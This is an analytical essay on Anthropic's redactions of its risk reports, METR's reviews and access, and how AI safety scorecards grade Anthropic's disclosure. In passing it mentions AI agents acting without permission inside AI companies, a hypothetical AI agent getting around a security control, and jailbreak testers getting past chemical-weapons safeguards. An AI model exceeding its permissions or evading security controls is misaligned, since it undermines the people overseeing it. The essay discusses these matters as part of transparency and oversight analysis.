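Anthropic writes each risk report in full for its own staff, then removes some text before publishing it. Readers can't judge what they would have learned from the missing text, so Anthropic has shown the full versions to outsiders, mostly METR. But text can also be removed from METR's own publications when they draw on confidential material. In October 2025 METR found Anthropic's cuts small and justified. In November 2026 it announced that Anthropic had removed from METR's own assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

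### Anthropic's reasons for removing text

The May 2025 report on ASL-3 safeguards opens with a notice that the internal version contains more detail. In the notice, Anthropic names three kinds of sensitive content: proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining.

The first reason is commercial and the second is about information hazards. The third, that an analysis is preliminary, should stop applying once the analysis is finished. Anthropic also didn't apply it strictly, since the public version has an appendix of preliminary results from a trial involving a recently discovered jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards).

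Anthropic did not remove everything about how well the safeguards worked. It reported that 339 testers got past an earlier version of them on a first question about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 50 hours' work. It also published what it pays people who find such weaknesses, between $1,500 and $26,000. But the notice gives reasons for the document's redactions as a whole without linking them to particular cuts, so someone who wants to challenge a cut doesn't know whether to argue about weapons or trade secrets.

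By October 2025, when it published its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic had reduced its reasons for redaction to two. It removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse and text that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". That wording makes commercial cuts harder to justify, since harm to the business isn't enough if the public would gain more from reading the text.

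Anthropic itself weighed what to redact, but it asked METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing team to comment on the redactions. Both could read all the redacted text, as could Anthropic's technical staff more broadly. This access is a modest protection against a misleading redaction, because many employees could have noticed one.

### The first review of the cuts

Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions in the pilot report on four criteria. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was mostly favourable.

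| Criterion | METR's finding |
|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove? | Relatively little: technical details of training and data filtering, differences between model generations, the status of internal research |
| Justification: do the stated reasons fit? | Yes, all the removed text was either a misuse risk or commercially sensitive |
| Balance: does secrecy outweigh the public's interest? | Yes, publication would have had little benefit or done harm |
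| Materiality: does the missing text matter to METR's assessment? | Yes, in two places |

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred. Only someone with both versions can confirm this, because people who read only the redacted version can't see an unmarked cut.

Both of the redactions that mattered concerned comparisons between models. Anthropic had used the redacted material in one to rule out a dramatic difference in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. The other covered the differences between Opus 4 and the slightly newer Opus 4.1, and Anthropic wanted to extend its conclusions to the newer model. METR agreed that the conclusions applied to Opus 4.1, but it relied on information the public couldn't see.

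METR recommended summarizing the missing material. Anthropic then added that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute used to train Opus 4 and some details about Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate itself.

This seems a reasonable compromise. Anthropic refused to give Stanford its compute figures, among other information, but here the number only had to show that there had been no dramatic jump. METR could see the number and confirm that. Readers lost some precision, but they knew what kind of evidence was missing and what an outside reviewer had concluded from it.

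METR's access went beyond the blacked-out text. It received:

- the Stress-Testing team's internal review of the report
- unredacted sample data from the alignment assessments in the Claude 4 card
- the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not reached the ASL-4 threshold for autonomy
- written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees

Some of METR's questions were about things the cards leave out. It asked how far training might have put pressure on the model's written reasoning. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or documents it relied on, such as the Claude 4 card. A separate checklist covered assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

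The review improved the report before the public saw it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems by then, although METR had also added new issues to the list. Anthropic and METR cooperated on the review, and METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game it.

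### Evidence that was never in the report

For its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version.

For the May review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR still had those five passages and also received a confidential supplement to the February risk report. METR says the supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions and follow-up from the staff survey.

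Anthropic had put this material in a separate document, so technically none of it was redacted. The requirement to disclose every redaction, which Anthropic added to its RSP in July, doesn't obviously address this. A company could move its most sensitive evidence into a supplement and publish a report with no redactions, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how much of the evidence is public. There is no sign that Anthropic used a separate document to avoid disclosure.

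METR (2026) learned from the supplement that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which no one could have found from the public report alone.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted it. That gives readers good reason not to worry about most of the redactions, even though they can't see what was removed.

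### The incident missing from the August report

Near the front, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses the scope of its redactions. The misalignment chapter ends with a review by a Claude model that had access to internal material. The model criticised the complete removal of one incident.

Removing a whole incident is more serious than removing technical details from it, because readers then can't tell what sort of failure occurred or compare it with others. If an AI agent got around a security control, for example, Anthropic could black out the name of the control and the method, and readers could still do both.

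Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for revealing alarming things in the August report that it didn't have to disclose, presuming that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". The Claude model's criticism shows that Anthropic did leave something out, but not silently, since it published the criticism. Only people with the internal report can say whether the incident was among the worst.

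Anthropic trained the Claude model that made this criticism, decided what it could read and controlled the publication of its views, so praise from it would have been very weak evidence. Its criticism is more credible because the company had no obvious reason to encourage it. But the model may be a poor judge of which details would be dangerous to publish, and outsiders can't examine its reasons without knowing what happened. An outside reviewer who has read the internal version could help by stating whether the incident affects the risk rating, without describing it.

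### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much wider access in the autumn. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

METR's work lasted from August 12 to October 29. About two and a half full-time people worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), or roughly six months of work for one person over the eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

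Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal systems. An ordinary employee presumably doesn't have unrestricted access either.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

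| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4×. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

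Much of the evidence that would help someone choose between those public numbers has not been published. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material.

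METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It says the table and descriptions elsewhere in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions. Even so, some cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

The table improves on simply saying that something is missing, because it shows readers which parts of the argument have public support, but it can't show how strong the hidden parts are. Public estimates run from 1.1× to 2.9×, so METR presumably relied heavily on the hidden evidence to conclude that the answer was near 2×. An outsider who thinks 1.4× is more likely can't find out whether that evidence would change their mind.

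Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redactions but found the main conclusion easy to believe. He thought it matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying and what anyone could observe about the pace of new models. This gives some independent support for the direction of METR's finding, but much weaker support for the size of the speed-up or the share of it that AI caused.

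### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added Anthropic's central estimate, which was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

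METR did its own calculation with the private figures and got 1.97× for one leading indicator, so it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR is right about that, because if an estimate is just below two and could be wrong in either direction, the true figure has a nearly even chance of being above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it would have put the chance lower, but still well above zero. Someone who read only "not yet" could easily have thought the company was sure, or that the real figure was 1.3.

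The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling in the pace of development as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

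Anthropic's public sentence may still have been true. It was about the speed-up from AI, whereas METR's headline figure includes every cause. Suppose the overall pace is *r* times the old one, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1 + 0.2(r − 1), and AI's own contribution is the ratio between the two:

AI speed-up = r ÷ (1 + 0.2(r − 1))

| Overall pace | Pace without AI's contribution | Speed-up from AI |
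|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.06× | 1.2× |
| 2× | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| 3× | 1.4× | 2.1× |

By METR's central figures, AI alone still hadn't doubled the pace by October, though at the top of METR's range it had. The calculation can't determine whether Anthropic crossed its threshold, because the 80% is only a guess and causes don't always combine this simply. But it shows why both "not yet" and "plausibly yes" are defensible, and why the public needed to know how close the estimate was.

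This problem is also harder to notice than a redaction, because an accurate sentence looks complete even when it is less informative than the original. METR noticed only because it had the private version to compare. Publishing "just below two" would hardly have helped a competitor, since Anthropic had already revealed that the figure was under two.

### Secrecy as a safety measure

Anthropic described its cuts to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, since a company loses its lead by giving away a useful method, but it can also be a safety reason. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing it could speed up every developer, including those with weaker safeguards, and leave less time to find out whether new models are safe.

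The argument fits what Anthropic has said elsewhere. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. It would be strange to ask for that and then tell competitors what had doubled Anthropic's own pace.

Disclosure is also especially difficult for AI research, because a company can't show that people rather than AI were responsible for an advance without explaining what the advance was. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities had jumped unusually far. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify came from human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It called the finding its most direct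 evidence and "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

Here the dangerous details are often the evidence itself, so even an honest company would find some heavy redaction hard to avoid. With biological weapons, a company can usually keep such details secret and still publish a score.

But this argument could justify redacting almost anything, including a training method, a rough figure for staff productivity or an embarrassing result, because nearly any detail of a leading company's research could help a rival a little. The argument is strongest for methods that another developer could copy, and much weaker for measurements, such as how much faster Anthropic completes a typical project with AI than without it. A rival might learn from such a figure that heavier use of AI is worthwhile, but they can already learn that from METR's published conclusion.

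Every one of these cuts also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to them. Commercial pressure can also favor disclosure. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress might well have appealed to investors. But a company can publish an impressive conclusion while withholding the details that would let others question it. Anthropic could make its safety argument more convincing by stating, for each kind of evidence it removes, whether the danger is that someone could copy a method or something else.

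Secrecy also creates a safety risk. If AI is speeding up AI research, governments may need to respond, and they need evidence to decide how. Amodei's proposals for legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. To enforce such a limit, regulators would have to measure the speed, and they would need much the same kind of evidence that Anthropic removed.

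### What a trusted reviewer can establish

METR's reviews differ in how much it saw as well as in how much it could publish.

| METR review | Non-public material it saw | What the public did not get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full pilot report, internal evidence, interviews | Small marked cuts to Anthropic's report, answers to METR's checklist |
| March 2026 | Full sabotage report and other materials | Five passages of Anthropic's report |
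| May 2026 | Those passages and a confidential supplement | The supplement |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the August report only | Nothing from METR's review |
| November 2026 | Private August report, company data, about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Heavier redaction doesn't by itself prove that a company has become less open, because reviewers with more access have more confidential information that they could reveal. The last two rows show reviews with different levels of access. Jurkovic and colleagues had no text redacted in October, but they called their review relatively lightweight. In November, METR had seen research data that Anthropic never intended to publish.

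The November terms were better for the public in one important way, because they let METR announce its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and readers might never have known that it existed. METR's right to make those disclosures makes even a heavily redacted assessment more valuable than an unredacted one that the company could have suppressed.

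Reviewers are most useful when they check facts. METR has confirmed that cuts were marked, found an error in a survey count, and compared a private estimate with its public wording. Two competent people with the same documents would probably agree on the results of all three checks.

A reviewer's interpretation of the evidence is harder to take on trust. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Brinsa describes the finding of a doubling as the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which implies that some did not share it. The redactions prevent other experts from examining and debating the evidence, as they normally would, so the public gets only one group's interpretation.

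METR itself considers this unsatisfactory. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it considers ideal.

METR can assess the data Anthropic gives it and ask for more, but however careful it is, it can't be certain that nothing important is missing. Fifteen interviews may not reveal a disagreement among staff who weren't interviewed. If a company can choose which evidence to remove, it can leave the public with a one-sided selection even when the reviewer's conclusion is honest.

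METR is mostly but not fully independent. It is funded by donations and refuses payment for its work, but it accepts access and tokens from AI companies and can't do these assessments without a company's cooperation. That could make a reviewer reluctant to offend the company. METR's record is reassuring, since it said publicly in May that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequate, and in November that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold.

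A second reviewer would help more than a longer statement from METR. If another group saw the same evidence and also arrived at about 2×, readers would have less reason to worry about METR's judgment. If that group arrived at 1.3×, readers would learn that the hidden evidence was weaker than METR's conclusion suggests. Anthropic would not have to publish any of its methods in either case.

### Parliament asks for the full report

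Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, sent a letter on November 27 to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that Byrne asked for, by December 4, either the complete METR assessment or an explanation of each redaction.

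Anthropic met the deadline but refused the request. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted material because that material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She gave this reason for all the cuts and didn't address them individually.

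In the letter, Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Anthropic's agreement has some value because the company knows the redacted evidence better than anyone. But Anthropic also chose the redactions, so its endorsement can't replace an outside check.

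Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

His main point is a good one. Anthropic's stated reason is that other developers might learn something, but they wouldn't learn it from a document that stayed confidential. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians aren't well placed to interpret ambiguous research data. Letting a technical adviser read the report on the committee's behalf would be a fairly simple answer to both problems. The UK AI Security Institute might be able to do this, since White says Anthropic already works with the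 institute and wants to continue.

Byrne asked for a confidential copy of the unredacted report by December 11.

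## How scorecards grade Anthropic's disclosure

Scorecards condense system cards, safety policies and other documents into a grade that customers, journalists and legislators can quickly understand. Three have covered Anthropic in detail: SaferAI's ratings, AI Lab Watch's scorecard, and the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

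SaferAI and the Institute both rank Anthropic first. But SaferAI no longer considers system cards, and the Institute's grade for information sharing is mostly about other things.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff gather evidence from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic answered. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

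The table compares these results with the summer and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| | Summer 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, overall | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI, overall | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic, information sharing | A- | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI, information sharing | B | B | B- |
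| Anthropic, risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI, risk assessment | C | B | C+ |

The Institute appears to round down, which can make a tiny change in score look important. OpenAI lost its C+ because its score fell by 0.03, and Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-. Anthropic's fall from A- to B+ is also weak evidence that it became less open. The indicators for information sharing stayed the same, but the panel gained a new member and the experts choose their own weights.

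Only two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern technical documents. These measure whether a company publishes its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic was the only company to publish both. Five more cover voluntary cooperation, such as signing the European code of practice or answering the Institute's survey. The rest cover incident reporting, leaders' openness about extreme risks, and the company's stance on safety laws. A company could score well on all ten and still publish a system card that omits attempt counts and doesn't explain its thresholds.

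The risk assessment domain is closer to the concerns of the cards' critics, since one of its indicators is how openly a company describes its elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because it tested for more kinds of risk and used more varied outside testers. One expert praised Anthropic's tests of AI research and scheming. Another objected that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". That is a little harsh, since METR had already published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, though none audited the tests in the cards.

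The experts also faulted every company for not running human uplift trials on its flagship model, though Anthropic chooses not to run them on models that get the stronger safeguards anyway.

The Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before Anthropic published the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. The grades therefore don't reflect that card, the August risk report or METR's wider access in the autumn.

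### How SaferAI scores a policy

In 2024 SaferAI graded everything a company had published, including system cards. It now grades only the company's safety policy, which for Anthropic is the RSP. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a policy is a continuing commitment, while a card may describe something a company did only once. They also thought grading every document could favour large companies, which publish more.

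Researchers scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of them divided up the initial scoring and two others checked it. Each score runs from 0% to 100% and comes with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of 12 companies |
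|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 17% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% |

Anthropic's one-point lead comes from its governance score and depends on the weight given to each group. If risk analysis counted for 40% and the other groups for 20% each, OpenAI would lead with 32.2% to Anthropic's 31.6%.

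The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 51%. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35% and no company did better than "weak" (Perrigo, 2025, *Top AI Companies Have ‘Unacceptable’ Risk Management, Studies Say*).

Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies on transparency of evaluation results, with 77% against 64% for OpenAI and Microsoft. It scored 90% for its commitments to share results with the public, governments, its staff and its board. Like every other company, it scored zero on commitments not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The category makes up only 1.25% of the total grade, so publishing far more about its tests would barely change a company's rank.

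### What SaferAI found missing

Anthropic's lowest scores include 7% for setting a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. For example, a company might state the highest yearly chance it would accept of its models contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. SaferAI gave Anthropic 25% for describing its tolerance in words and zero for probabilities, because Anthropic stated none. Anthropic also scored zero for the process of choosing a tolerance, such as consulting the public or regulators. None of the 12 companies expressed its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity.

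Because of this gap, readers of Anthropic's later risk reports had no stated limit to compare its ratings with, including when it raised its rating for weapons risk from "very low" to "low". Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which makes it hard for outsiders to notice if its standards slip.

Anthropic scored 50% for describing capability thresholds in words and 25% for putting numbers on them. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a sheet of scores on SaferAI's criteria from July 2025, listed 90% and 50% for the same items. The policy had probably not changed, because version 2.2 had been in force since May, but the wording of the criteria had become stricter. The July criteria required thresholds for "most" risks, and the later ones required them for "all" risks.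 Someone comparing the two sets of scores could easily conclude that the policy had become weaker.

SaferAI also checked whether each threshold had a matching standard for safeguards. Anthropic's standard for ASL-3 was that attackers with realistic resources should be highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help, but it had no standard for ASL-4. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else set a measurable limit, such as a maximum acceptable success rate for jailbreaks. Anthropic also didn't show in advance that meeting its standards would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

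One clause made the standards even less firm. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. The argument has some logic, but it makes the acceptable level of risk depend on how careless other companies are.

Anthropic did better on evaluations. It was the only company to get 100% for how often it tests, because its policy set both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. It got 75% for elicitation, compared with OpenAI's 90%. Anthropic had promised to match what realistic attackers could do and had named some methods, but it gave no specific quantities.

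Outside checks on those tests were weaker. Anthropic scored 10% for letting third parties vet its evaluation methods. It had committed to an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run every required test without assessing whether the tests were any good.

All of these scores are judgments on the policy. The cards fill some of the gaps and have others of their own:

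| SaferAI's complaint about the policy | What the system cards add |
|---|---|
| No numerical risk tolerance | Verbal ratings such as "low", with no stated limit |
| Few numerical thresholds | Many thresholds for single tests in the Claude 4 card, but little on where they came from |
| No specific quantities for elicitation | Budgets and attempts for some tests, not for others |
| Little outside vetting of test methods | Summaries of outsiders' own tests, which don't amount to vetting Anthropic's |
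| No safeguard standard for ASL-4 | Nothing, since this is for the policy to set |

The missing tolerance and ASL-4 standard are therefore faults in the policy that no card could have fixed. Anthropic could fix the unexplained thresholds and incomplete elicitation details without changing its policy, because these are mainly faults in the cards.

A company can also earn a high policy grade for promises it doesn't keep. In the July 2025 sheet, xAI scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance, eight times Anthropic's score. It had defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The same month, it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its risk tolerance score later fell to 13%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in policy grades. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati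 company that came third.

The 34% applies to a policy Anthropic no longer uses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, has sections on how to select outside reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews should contain. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute wants that change reversed, and still asks Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. According to the Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

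### AI Lab Watch

Of the scorecards, AI Lab Watch paid the closest attention to the system cards. Zach Stein-Perlman redid its contents from scratch in 2025, covering companies' wider safety practices as well as their policies. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% or 100% was supposed to mean, while someone in the same discussion defended the numbers as much better than nothing.

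A company's grade can depend heavily on the evidence a scorecard uses. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and SaferAI gave it 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to SaferAI's focus on written commitments. Meta's policy described its threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly than Google DeepMind's did. AI Lab Watch also looked at what the companies did.

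AI Lab Watch no longer seems to be maintained. The Future of Life Institute dates the site's last update to September 15, 2025, before Anthropic published its first risk report. AI Lab Watch's objections to the Claude 4 card still stand, but its scores are too old to judge Anthropic by now.

The Institute's index uses Stein-Perlman's list of companies' safety research. It also takes its criteria for safety policies and some of its evidence from SaferAI, though the Institute's own experts do the grading. The agreement between the Institute and SaferAI that Anthropic leads is therefore weaker confirmation than two fully separate assessments would provide.

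### How much Anthropic disclosed, and whether it was enough

In 2025 the Institute and AI Lab Watch both examined the weapons chapter of the Claude 4 card and came away with very different impressions. The Future of Life Institute compared it with other companies' documents:

| Developer and model | Length of card | Pages on severe risks | Detail on chemical and biological tests |
|---|---|---|---|
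| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 122 pages | 36 | High |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 pages | 16 | Moderate |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 pages | 8 | Moderate |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 pages | 1 | Minimal |

The Institute credited Anthropic with "10+ evaluations" for chemical and biological weapons and listed ten by name. Stein-Perlman read the same pages and complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how the results showed that Sonnet 4 was safe to release under ASL-2.

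Both were right. A count of tests gives all ten equal weight, but three concerned the higher ASL-4 level and so had little bearing on that decision, and several of the other seven were of little use for clearing Sonnet 4.

The cybersecurity entry has a similar problem. The Institute noted a high level of detail and quantitative results, but its list included the three cyber ranges, for which Anthropic had given no Opus 4 figures.

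The Institute measured how much Anthropic disclosed, while Stein-Perlman asked whether Anthropic had disclosed enough to support its conclusion. Five more biology tests in the card, each with a score and a human comparison, would have improved the Institute's table but left Stein-Perlman's objection just as strong. A page on how Anthropic weighed the seven results could have answered most of his objection, though it would hardly have changed the table.

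The amount of disclosure still matters. Stein-Perlman could find the weak points in Anthropic's argument only because the card included so much detail, and nobody could do the same with Meta's single page. But people who see "high level of detail" may assume that someone has checked the reasoning.

Not all of the Institute's experts made that assumption. The table was background for their grading, and one expert warned in the summer 2025 edition that an explicit link between a test and the risk was "usually absent" from companies' documents. Anthropic got an A- for information sharing in that edition but a C+ for risk assessment.

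Anthropic now puts much of its safety argument in its risk reports, so a grader who reads only the system cards will miss that part. But a separate report doesn't guarantee a better argument, as METR found with the February report's section on automated research.

### Whether grades punish candour

Scorecards discourage the openness they are supposed to reward if they mark a company down for publishing an embarrassing result but don't penalize one that never ran the test.

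Overall grades mostly don't measure disclosure. DeepSeek and Mistral disclosed very little about risk assessment, and both got an F for it in the 2026 index. The Future of Life Institute's experts praised Alibaba for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave.

The objection is stronger for individual items. When the experts graded companies that had published almost nothing about whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate, but others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. A company that discloses little can therefore appear to have a clean record. The Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

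Specific promises also carry a risk, because California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework and a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argue that such policies are meant to provide this accountability. SaferAI's scoring also favors firm commitments, giving "we will" more credit than "we may".

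Mistral made a different complaint about the 2026 index, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the Institute's approach penalises open models, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. That may excuse Mistral from some safeguards, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't publish its own test results.

Anthropic objected to Stanford's index because some disclosures don't make development more responsible. That is a good argument against counting every disclosure equally. A grader could address it by giving the most credit for information that lets readers test a safety conclusion, including results that count against the company, and by scoring an unexplained omission lower than a reported bad result.
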